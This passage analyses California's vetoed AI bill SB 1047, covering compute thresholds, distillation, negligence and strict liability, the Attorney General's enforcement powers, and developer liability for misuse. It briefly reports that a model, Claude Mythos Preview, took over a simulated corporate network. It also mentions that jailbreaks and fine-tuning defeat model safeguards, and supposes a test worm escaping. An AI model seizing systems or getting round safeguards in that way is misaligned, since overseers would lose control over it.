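These complaints have opposite remedies. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is a broader law, and the veto left large models unregulated along with small ones. If the problem is strict rules for basic functions, the remedy is a narrower law. Both complaints can be valid, since a threshold can miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, but they justify a veto only if the bill would have done more harm than good. Newsom asserted that it would, without showing it. His remark about a false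 sense of security comes closest to an argument, because a weak law can be worse than none if it persuades people that somebody has dealt with the problem. But he offered no evidence that SB 1047 would have had this effect.

The point about deployment is sound for many AI harms. A model that ranks job applicants can discriminate whatever its size, and Heim and Koessler agree that such harms need rules on how people use AI, with no compute threshold. The point applies less well to SB 1047's critical harms, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask for it through an ordinary chat window, which no regulator would class as a high-risk environment. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that restrictions on use would come after the dangerous system existed, and that nobody could enforce them. He overstated the problem of enforcement, since a state can inspect a hospital or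 an electricity company, though it cannot easily inspect a person with a downloaded model.

Newsom's argument was stronger for harm from models acting on their own. How much damage an autonomous system can do depends heavily on what it controls. A modest model in charge of a chemical plant, which SB 1047 would not have covered, may be more dangerous than a powerful one that drafts letters.

The bill regulated the developer of a model, so a company that used the model for a basic function, such as summarising emails, would have had no separate testing to do. A general-purpose model performs basic and dangerous functions with the same weights, so its developer cannot take precautions for only the dangerous ones.

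Supporters could partly answer the demand for adaptability by pointing to the operation counts, which the Government Operations Agency would have revised every year from 2027. The bill required the agency to consider the compute used to train models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost floor. On the assumptions used above, $100 million would buy about 1.6×10^26 operations by the start of 2027, so cutting the count from 10^26 to 10^24 would have brought in no new models. In practice, the agency could only have narrowed the law, so it could not have extended it to small models even if Newsom's worry about them proved right.

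### Small models, distillation and compute after training

Two months before the veto, Hooker (2024) made the technical version of Newsom's case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, which published a policy summary of the essay titled *The Limits of Thresholds*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so a legislature cannot know whether it has set the number correctly.

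Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). That difference in size overstates the case against SB 1047, because the bill measured training compute instead of parameters. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, which gives roughly 7×10^23 operations for Llama and 4×10^24 for Falcon. Her objection still holds, since Falcon did worse with about five times the compute. But both models were far below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so comparing them provides little evidence about which models will be first to show a new danger.

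Better data and training methods steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based regulation. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should not always respond by lowering the threshold. They say regulators should raise it if experience shows that models at some level are harmless, and may also want to raise it if cheap computing brings small developers within its scope. SB 1047's threshold would have risen as prices fell, whatever regulators had learned about the models.

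The most foreseeable gap in the thresholds was specialised models. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen while using a tiny fraction of a chatbot's compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no similar provision. Its whistleblower clause protected employees who warned about dangerous models of any size, but only if they worked for the developer of a covered model or for one of that developer's contractors.

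A company can also get a capable model with less compute by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related techniques can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. They describe a company that trains a powerful teacher, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. SB 1047 covered more of this case than they suggest. Its duties began before a covered model's training, so the unreleased teacher would have needed a safety protocol and secure weights. Using the teacher to produce training data for another model arguably went beyond its own training and testing, which would have triggered the risk assessment as well. It is less clear whether the bill covered the student. Pistillo and Villalobos think the student might have counted as a derivative, but the bill defined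 derivatives as copies, and a model trained from scratch is not obviously a copy. A rival that distilled the teacher by buying access to it and saving the answers would probably have had no duties under the bill.

Further training of a model just below the threshold raises a similar problem. If a model was trained with 9×10^25 operations and its owner later added 2×10^25 more, the total would exceed 10^26, but Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting fine-tuning only when the starting model was already covered. A court might instead have treated the extra work as part of the original training, because the bill defined "fine-tuning" as adjusting a trained covered model and this model was not yet covered. The European Union's AI Act avoids this ambiguity by counting the cumulative total.

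Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting later training once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They base this on a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Under that law, reducing loss by 2 percent, about the smallest change that researchers can reliably detect, takes 14.4 percent more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations, which was 30 percent of the original compute for a model at the threshold but only 6 percent for a model trained with five times as much compute.

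Compute used after training is even harder to fit into a threshold. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or generate many answers and keep the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each request can match the effect of about 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26. They doubt that many companies would do this to avoid regulation, since it makes every request expensive. That reasoning applies to mass-market products, but an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay a thousand times the usual price for an answer. SB 1047 did not count this compute, though its required tests could have accounted for it in models that were already covered.

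Developers can also split a training run across several data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that the bill's identity checks applied only to a customer using enough resources to train a covered model. If a developer had divided the work among providers, each provider's share might have been too small to trigger the checks. The developer would still have had to count the compute used across all of them, so splitting the run would not have removed its duties, but it would have made violations easier to hide.

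Some of these gaps come from accounting rules and can be fixed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count everything they spend on the way to a finished system, including training a teacher model, but leave out work done only to reduce risks to society. It also proposes that either cost or compute be enough to trigger the law. SB 1047 required both, so a developer could avoid the law by staying under one threshold. Switching to "either" would have changed little at first, because the bill's cost figure covered only computing and so largely repeated the operation count. Over time, it would have removed the dollar floor's protection for small developers, and Andreessen Horowitz's export-control comparison would have become fair.

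### Which models would the bill have caught?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Even at the lowest price in the table above, a run of that size costs nearly $200 million, so the bill would easily have covered it.

Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released in February. It attributed this to the large gains OpenAI was getting from additional training after the main run, and expected later models to use more compute again. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, but as a precaution it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Training GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10^26 operations. If GPT-5 took fewer, the bill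 would have required an audit for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, even though OpenAI was more worried about GPT-5.

Heim and Koessler had not expected later training to matter so much. They recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a general model. But they acknowledged that changes made after the main run could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. By 2025, those later improvements explained more about which models were capable than the compute used in the main run did.

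Outsiders can't tell whether other models that caused concern would have met the thresholds, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. These models include Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter protections, and Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the simulated corporate network. The bill might well have covered both, but this is an inference from the fact that a frontier company made them.

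The clearest case of a capable model outside the bill is DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company. Its widely quoted training budget was $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Casper and colleagues object that this figure leaves out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3. But that cost would have had to exceed $94 million for the bill to cover V3, and the bill did not clearly require anyone to count it. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer could come close to the leading models while spending far too little on a single training run to be covered, though no one has shown that the model could cause a critical harm.

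The developer of a harmless covered model would have had to pay for tests, a protocol and an audit after spending more than $100 million on computing. But nobody would have had to test a dangerous model that fell outside the bill. This suggests that the thresholds were too high, at least for companies that could easily afford an audit.

### Other ways to draw the line

Newsom's preferred alternative, to regulate according to actual risk, suggests a capability trigger, under which duties would apply to any model that tests show has certain dangerous abilities. This trigger is more closely tied to the harms the law was meant to prevent, but a developer can't test a model before training it, so it would not know beforehand whether it had to secure the weights. Somebody would also have to decide which models to test, and a compute threshold is one way to do that. The tests would have to be good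 enough to base legal duties on, and people disagreed about whether they were.

An earlier version of SB 1047 included a "similar performance" test, which was closer to what Newsom wanted. Wiener dropped the test in June to reassure small developers, which let Newsom fault the bill for ignoring small models.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a top percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would keep up with the technology, but it would cover the same share of models whether none or many of them were dangerous. Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether a planned model would be covered.

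Another approach regulates the company instead of the model. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed "entity-based" regulation, with a trigger such as a developer's annual spending on AI research and development. SB 53, the successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed in September 2025, partly adopts this approach. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the $100 million cost floor, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

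A rule based on the company would deal with several of the problems above. If a large developer's duties applied to everything it built, it could not avoid them by distilling a big model into a small one, and GPT-5 would be covered whether or not it used more compute than GPT-4.5. SB 53 achieves only part of this, because its definition of a frontier model still depends on compute. A revenue trigger would also miss a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing, which a spending trigger would catch.

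Neither trigger would cover a small group with a specialised biological model. To cover such a group, a legislature could copy the separate threshold for biological data in Biden's order, or follow the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. California could have given its new board the same power, which would have addressed Newsom's point about small models without requiring every small developer to hire an auditor.

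## Was the duty of reasonable care ordinary negligence law?

Wiener argued that the law already required every AI developer to take reasonable care, so the bill added little to their legal exposure. His opponents argued that it created a new kind of liability. The answer depends on what negligence law required of AI developers in 2024, and on section 22606 of the bill, which listed what the Attorney General could seek in court.

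### How negligence works

Negligence belongs to tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which people who suffer harm can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the person suing has to show that each of four elements is more likely than not:

- duty, meaning that the defendant owed the injured person some care (courts define this so broadly that defendants seldom contest it);
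- breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
- causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection between them is not too remote or unforeseeable;
- injury, which usually has to be harm to someone's body or property.

Under ordinary negligence law, people can sue over carelessness only if it harmed someone. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anything. The driver may get a traffic ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence.

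Subdivision (a) of *Civil Code section 1714* sets out California's general rule of ordinary care. It excuses a defendant to the extent that the victim's own carelessness caused the injury, but it has no exception for software.

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. One hypothetical case comes from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*: researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. Suppose that better isolation of the test machines would have cost $2 million a year. Suppose also that it would have cut the annual chance of an escape that does $1 billion of damage from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The isolation would then have prevented an expected

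(0.01 − 0.005) × $1 billion = $5 million

of damage a year. That is more than it cost, so a developer that went without it was negligent. At a cost of $8 million, going without it would have been reasonable on this test. The sum has the same form as the break-even calculation for the whole law, and the same weakness, because nobody knows the probabilities. In practice, juries seldom do the arithmetic. They listen to experts and decide what a sensible developer would have done.

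The developer might argue that none of its competitors isolated their test machines any better. That would help its defence but would not settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. Otherwise, companies could excuse their carelessness by showing that their whole industry was equally careless.

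Departing from industry custom hurts a defendant's case more than following it helps. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a strong sign of negligence. Choi thinks a reasonable AI developer would have to know the commonly used techniques, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people had put into practice.

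### Wiener's claim of continuity

On 1 July 2024, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the two investment firms had warned about liability without mentioning that people harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer. He called the liability in SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow" by comparison. He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only if the model had cost more than $100 million to train, the developer had failed to test it or to reduce the risk, and a catastrophe then occurred.

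Wiener was right that developers could already be sued. The general duty of care covers new technologies without a new statute, and plaintiffs have since relied on it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists about a dozen recent lawsuits against AI developers, many of them over suicides and other harm to chatbot users. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the parties settled it in January 2026 along with four related cases. None of these suits concerns anything like a critical harm, so they don't show how a court would handle one. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and they thought states might well differ on developers' liability for harm that a third party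 causes with a model.

The word "narrow" is misleading, however, because the bill added to existing liability. Under section 22608, the new duties applied in addition to those in other laws and took away no existing remedy. An injured person could still have sued for negligence, and the Attorney General could have sued as well. The injured person might even have had a stronger case than before, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

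### Contracts and economic loss

Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that existing liability was smaller than Wiener suggested. Most people use software under a contract with its developer, and courts often refuse to let a party to a contract sue for negligence over purely financial losses. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision.

In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a homeowner claimed that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change the terms of his mortgage. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye rejected the claim under the economic loss doctrine, which bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when the claims would disrupt the parties' contractual arrangements. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2022) reports that the decision was unanimous and quotes the court's definition of such losses as "pecuniary losses unaccompanied by property damage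 or personal injury".

That definition defeats most of the firm's argument, because *Sheen* is irrelevant to mass casualties. A person who dies in an epidemic has suffered a personal injury and has probably never signed a contract with the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the general duty of care does not come from contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it. A company owes the duty to everyone it foreseeably endangers.

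The firm had a better case on cyberattacks, though it needed a different precedent. If an attack shut down the banks for a week, businesses could lose $500 million in sales even if nobody was hurt and no equipment broke. The closest California precedent concerns a natural gas leak near Los Angeles that drove residents away and left local businesses without their customers. The trial judge let the businesses sue, reasoning that companies which do not pay the full cost of accidents "will underinvest in precautions". In *Southern Cal. Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover these purely financial losses. Negligence claims by businesses that lost sales in a banking attack would probably fail for the same reason. But SB 1047 counted $500 million of "damage" from an attack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, without requiring that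 the damage be physical. So the bill probably covered some financial disasters that negligence law does not.

Section 22606 also voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to a product. Customers could not have waived the Attorney General's claims anyway, so the section would mainly have affected indemnity clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the developer's legal costs. The bill also required courts to treat related companies as jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to escape liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated recovery.

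### Duties before release

Andreessen Horowitz's second argument was stronger. The bill's duties began before release and applied even to developers who might never sell or release a model. The firm noted that even strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies only to a company that sells or distributes a defective product.

Negligence law also applies to conduct before release. In the worm case, a court could find fault with the way the researchers ran an internal test, but only after the worm had caused damage. Under SB 1047, a developer could break the law before it had trained anything.

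| Question | Negligence law | SB 1047, enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue? | Anyone the carelessness has injured | The Attorney General; employees in some whistleblower cases |
| Is an injury necessary? | Yes | Not for court orders; most civil penalties need harm, theft or an imminent threat |
| When does the duty begin? | When conduct foreseeably endangers others, but nobody can sue until an injury follows | Before training starts |
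| Written protocol | Optional, but useful evidence of care | Compulsory, and public except for permitted redactions |
| Audit | Optional | Every year from 2026 |
| Signed statement | None | Every year, to the Attorney General |
| Penalties | Compensation, with punitive damages for serious misconduct | Up to 10 percent of the training compute cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation; damages as well |
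| Contracts that shift liability | Often valid between the parties, but not binding on strangers | Void, so far as they concern liability under the bill |

One of the firm's complaints about these duties was that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through a public records request. That complaint no longer applied by September, because the enrolled bill exempted from the Public Records Act the protocols and audit reports that developers gave the Attorney General.

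### What section 22606 allowed

Wiener's phrase about a catastrophe does not match the enrolled text. The Attorney General could have sued over any violation of the act. A developer would have owed a civil penalty if the violation caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or if it constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". None of these conditions requires a critical harm. A single death could have been enough, and so could an imminent threat that injured no one.

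The phrase was no more accurate when Wiener wrote it. In July, the bill allowed civil penalties in more cases than the final version did, because the August amendments narrowed them. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) describes the bill as of May, when it already let the Attorney General seek an injunction against a violation that posed an imminent threat.

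Critics made the opposite charge, that developers would be liable without having harmed anyone. This was largely true of court orders and mostly untrue of fines. Section 22606 listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without requiring harm or danger. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a developer had started training without a safety protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order it to write one, and perhaps to suspend training until it had. The judge could have refused, but a developer that disobeyed such an order would have been in contempt of court, so a procedural failure could eventually have cost it money.

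Andreessen Horowitz objected that the early August text expressly let a court order the full shutdown or deletion of a model, which could have cut off startups that relied on it. The legislature removed those words from the section. A judge could still have granted "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which might have included a shutdown in an extreme case.

A few fines also required no harm. A developer that punished a whistleblower could have owed a penalty set by the Labor Code, and a company renting out computing power could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation of its duties under the bill. The section also listed monetary and punitive damages without stating a condition, but a court would presumably have required that someone suffered a loss, since damages compensate for one.

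Three details of the wording could have caused disputes.

The word "imminent" clearly describes "risk" but may not describe "threat". If it does not, any threat to public safety, however distant, would have met the condition, which would then have excluded very little. A court would probably have applied "imminent" to both, since the word would otherwise have had little effect.

The section also did not specify whose property had to be stolen. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity and someone stole the model's weights, the developer's violation would have helped cause the theft of its own property. Read literally, the section would have penalized the developer for that theft. Such a penalty would have had some justification, because stolen weights can endanger other people, but the developer would have owed it before any outsider was hurt.

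The third detail is a numbering mistake in the penalties for auditors. The section cited paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which covered the developer's duty to publish the report, instead of paragraph (7), which banned auditors from knowingly making misrepresentations. The mistake would have mattered little, because the same sentence also penalised auditors for any intentional violation.

### The case of a fatal car crash

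People who read the section closely in 2024 disagreed about whether the Attorney General could have collected a civil penalty after a smaller accident. The disputed case was one in which a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and the company that trained the car's model had a much worse safety protocol than comparable developers.

Even if the driving model were large enough to be covered, the company would be liable under the bill only if it had also violated the bill. One death is not a critical harm, so the crash alone would not prove that the company had neglected its duty to guard against critical harms, but the protocol might. If the protocol contained no testing procedure, the company would have broken the law before training began, whether or not the car ever hit anyone.

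Causation is the hardest part. The penalty was for a violation that causes death, so the Attorney General would have had to show that the violation led to the death, not just that the company had broken the rules and its car had killed somebody. If the protocol omitted a test of whether the model would help with biological weapons, adding that test would not have saved the pedestrian. But if the company never tested how the model behaved without human supervision, and such a test would have revealed the fault behind the crash, the missing test contributed to the death.

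The company could reply that the legislature wrote these duties to prevent mass casualties, and that a traffic death is the wrong kind of harm. Negligence courts accept some arguments of this type, and Choi lists an unexpected category of risk among the things that can break the causal chain between a careless act and an injury. The reply would be weaker if every car the company operated had the same fault. A fleet driving with limited human oversight could cause mass casualties, and the driving might be bad enough to be a crime of gross negligence if a person did it. That would fall within the bill's third category of critical harm. The Attorney General could also argue that a faulty fleet still on the road was an imminent threat to public safety.

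A penalty for an ordinary crash was therefore unlikely but possible. Either way, the pedestrian's family could have sued the company without waiting for the Attorney General.

### Was the standard too vague?

Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill "troublingly vague". The version it criticised required a protocol that would "provide reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk, and defined this only as not meaning full or practical certainty. The firm also objected that the definition of artificial intelligence left words such as "outputs" and "influence" undefined. It argued that developers would hold back until courts clarified these terms, and that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly if they carry criminal penalties. Wiener had already answered a similar complaint from Y Combinator by inviting the firms to suggest clearer wording.

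The definition of artificial intelligence was a minor problem. It was broad, but the compute and cost thresholds kept ordinary software out of the bill. The objection to "reasonable assurance" was more serious, but the August amendments removed that phrase along with the perjury penalty. The final text also listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

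- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in content and in practice, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

These were "relevant but not conclusive", which is how negligence law treats custom. A developer whose protocol matched its rivals' would have had good evidence of care, but a judge could still have decided, as in the tugboat case, that they were all doing too little. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols, so each could have seen much of what its competitors were doing. In an ordinary lawsuit, that information often comes out only after somebody has been hurt.

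The fourth consideration dealt with a known fault in negligence law. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating a danger because a written record of it could help someone sue. They suggest that legislatures either require the investigation or treat it as evidence of care, and SB 1047 did both. Two years later, Ramakrishnan cited this problem as one of his main reasons for wanting regulation as well as lawsuits. Society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and he concluded that liability after the fact is "in certain respects perverse" because it discourages them from looking.

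The standard was still imprecise. Choi argues that reasonable care works well where people agree on good practice, but less well where experts are deeply divided. Software engineers have long disagreed about what counts as reasonable development. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI because few companies build the leading models and they use similar methods. But he notes that the federal standards institute, in its own framework for managing AI risk, acknowledges a lack of consensus about how to measure that risk.

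Choi therefore suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers might suit AI better. Under this "customary care" standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice, and they may follow a minority school of thought. SB 1047 did not go as far as adopting this standard. Customary care would have given developers more certainty, but because there are so few of them, it would also have let them largely set their own standard. Choi answers that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, but that seems too little protection against mass casualties.

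AI developers, like everyone else in California, already had to take reasonable care, so the objection that the term is vague would apply equally to existing negligence law. The objection is stronger when it is about timing. After an accident, a jury can ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented it, but in a case brought before any accident, a court would have had to decide whether a developer's whole safety programme was good enough without being able to tell from an accident which part mattered.

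The bill also prohibited releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was stricter than a duty of care because it made no exception for a developer that had taken reasonable care and misjudged the risk. The four considerations did not clearly apply to this provision, because the legislature wrote them for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care. A court might have held that a risk is unreasonable only if a careful developer would have recognised it, but the text did not guarantee that reading.

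### Would strict liability have been better?

Some supporters of regulation thought a duty of care was too weak. Weil, a law professor, argued that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a developer can take every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster. He preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. He was writing in May, when the bill still had the limited duty exemption, and he objected that a developer could escape liability by making a reasonable mistake about its model. The exemption was removed in June, but a developer could still have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

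In the worm example, after the developer has isolated its test machines, there is still a 0.5 percent annual chance of $1 billion in damage, or $5 million a year in expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss because the developer has taken reasonable care, whereas strict liability shifts it to the developer, who then has a reason to look for further precautions that courts don't yet know to require. Weil argued that it is very hard to prove a safety plan was inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one at the time.

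He found support in an existing doctrine. Courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which few people carry out and which pose a significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a model with 10^26 operations is uncommon. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that the doctrine could conceivably apply, but they note that courts rarely add activities to the list. Courts also tend not to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control, as happens when a developer publishes a model's weights.

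Weil answered the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so building a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, has since given the best reply, which is that a developer does not receive all the value its model creates. If a model helps thousands of companies repair their software and helps one criminal break into a bank, the developer receives only part of the value of the repairs but would have to pay for all the damage from the break-in. It might then withhold an ability that benefits the public overall. Under negligence, a court can count those wider benefits when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable.

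Ramakrishnan defends negligence law only with changes, because he sees two gaps in it. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine, because the loss is purely financial. A victim may also face high legal costs in proving carelessness, even when a model has behaved outrageously. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care in cases like the sales agent's and to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. SB 1047 would not have made either change for private plaintiffs.

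Strict liability also has a limit in the worst cases, because a company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the part it can't pay. Weil recognised this and proposed compulsory insurance, along with large punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurance would fully solve the problem, because insurers usually cap what they pay and may be unable to insure such risks.

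The case for strict liability is strong when a company can afford to pay and the harm can be traced to it. But for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, duties that apply before harm occurs matter more than the choice between strict liability and negligence. Weil called the bill's precautions reasonable and wanted to add strict liability to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

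### Which duties were new

The bill's central obligation was familiar from negligence law. Its drafters referred to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care", as though the duty already existed, and Choi welcomed that passage as a step toward negligence. If a model had injured people, a California court could already have asked whether its developer had tested it sensibly, secured it and added appropriate safeguards. Wiener's claim of continuity is well supported for these duties.

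The administrative duties were new. Negligence law does not require anyone to write and publish a protocol, hire an auditor, report incidents or send the Attorney General a signed statement. Nor does it require a developer to be able to shut a model down, although a jury might find it careless not to have that ability. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was partly new. Releasing such a model might already have been negligent, but only people it injured could have sued, and only after they were injured.

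Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that the bill would have created new liability, but wrong to suggest that contracts already protected developers from most of what the bill covered. The bill's largest change would have been to let the state enforce a standard of care before anyone was hurt.

SB 53, the bill's successor, dropped the duty of reasonable care but kept much of the paperwork. Ramakrishnan notes that its opening findings mention developers "taking due care", but findings do not create a duty. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. The Attorney General does not have to show that the failure injured or endangered anyone. California thus enacted several of SB 1047's duties that had no counterpart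 in negligence law, and left reasonable care to the courts.

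## Should a developer answer for misuse by others?

In most of the disasters that worried SB 1047's supporters, a criminal would use a model that somebody else had built. Many opponents thought only the criminal should be legally responsible, while supporters thought a developer whose carelessness had made the crime possible should be too.

### The tool-maker's argument

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the research team Google Brain, gave the best-known version of the opponents' case in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor, he wrote, is a technology. It becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose their blenders along with the bombs. His argument has four steps:

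1. A model is a general-purpose tool.
2. Whether it causes harm depends on the application.
3. Its maker can neither foresee nor control the applications.
4. The law should therefore bind the people who build and use applications, and leave the maker alone.

The startup investor Y Combinator and about 140 AI startups made the same argument in a June 2024 letter. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the letter as saying that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them".

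Misuse is harder to guard against because models are general-purpose tools. Ramakrishnan, who favours regulation, agrees that the developer of a model for one narrow task has far fewer misuses to anticipate, and that a wide range of risks is hard to insure. California law is also lenient toward companies in the motor maker's position. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the state's Supreme Court held that a company that sold valves and pumps for warships was not liable for asbestos in parts made by other companies. It allowed an exception where a company's own product contributed substantially to the harm.

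The claim that harm depends on the application is only partly true of AI. Nobody can tell from a motor whether it will end up in a blender or a bomb, and a model that can find flaws in software can likewise help people repair it or attack it. But a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, while a motor maker has no equivalent safeguard. Ng replied that these safeguards fail. Fine-tuning removes them from open models, and "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's training, defeat them in closed ones. He was right that nobody can make a model impossible to misuse. But the bill mainly required developers to take reasonable care, and a safeguard can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can get around it.

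In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and dozens of other researchers asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to do massive damage. Newsom's objection about deployment had the same problem, because a state can inspect a hospital much more easily than a person using a chatbot.

Ng asked in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* how a developer could describe the harms its model might enable when leading researchers were unsure themselves. But negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the details. Leading developers had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for misuse, including whether the models made weapons easier to develop. They could hardly call that kind of misuse unforeseeable a year later, though they did not know how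 likely it was or what form it would take.

Ng also argued that models, like motors, have vastly more good uses than bad ones. That is surely right, but the number of uses matters less than how bad the worst ones are, and no misuse of a blender motor would cause $500 million of damage. If one use of a model in a hundred million helped to cause that much, the average harm would be $5 a use, which is more than many chatbot answers are worth. At one use in ten billion, it would be 5 cents.

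The last step is the weakest. Ng's imaginary law makes the motor company liable whenever anyone uses a motor harmfully, and no version of SB 1047 did that. Someone can reject such a law and still think a careless developer should sometimes be liable, as Ramakrishnan does. He describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents, and he thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. But he also attributes to Ng the view that developers should never answer for misuse, and calls that view "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

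### Cars, medicines and dangerous germs

Y Combinator's letter called for rules no more burdensome than those other technologies had faced. Those rules vary a great deal.

| Product | What US law requires of the maker or holder | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Meet federal safety standards and recall defective vehicles; no duty to screen drivers | Crashes are foreseeable, but each harms few people, and states license drivers |
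| Aircraft | Get government approval of the design before sale; report and fix faults found later | One fault can kill hundreds of people, and makers stay in contact with airlines |
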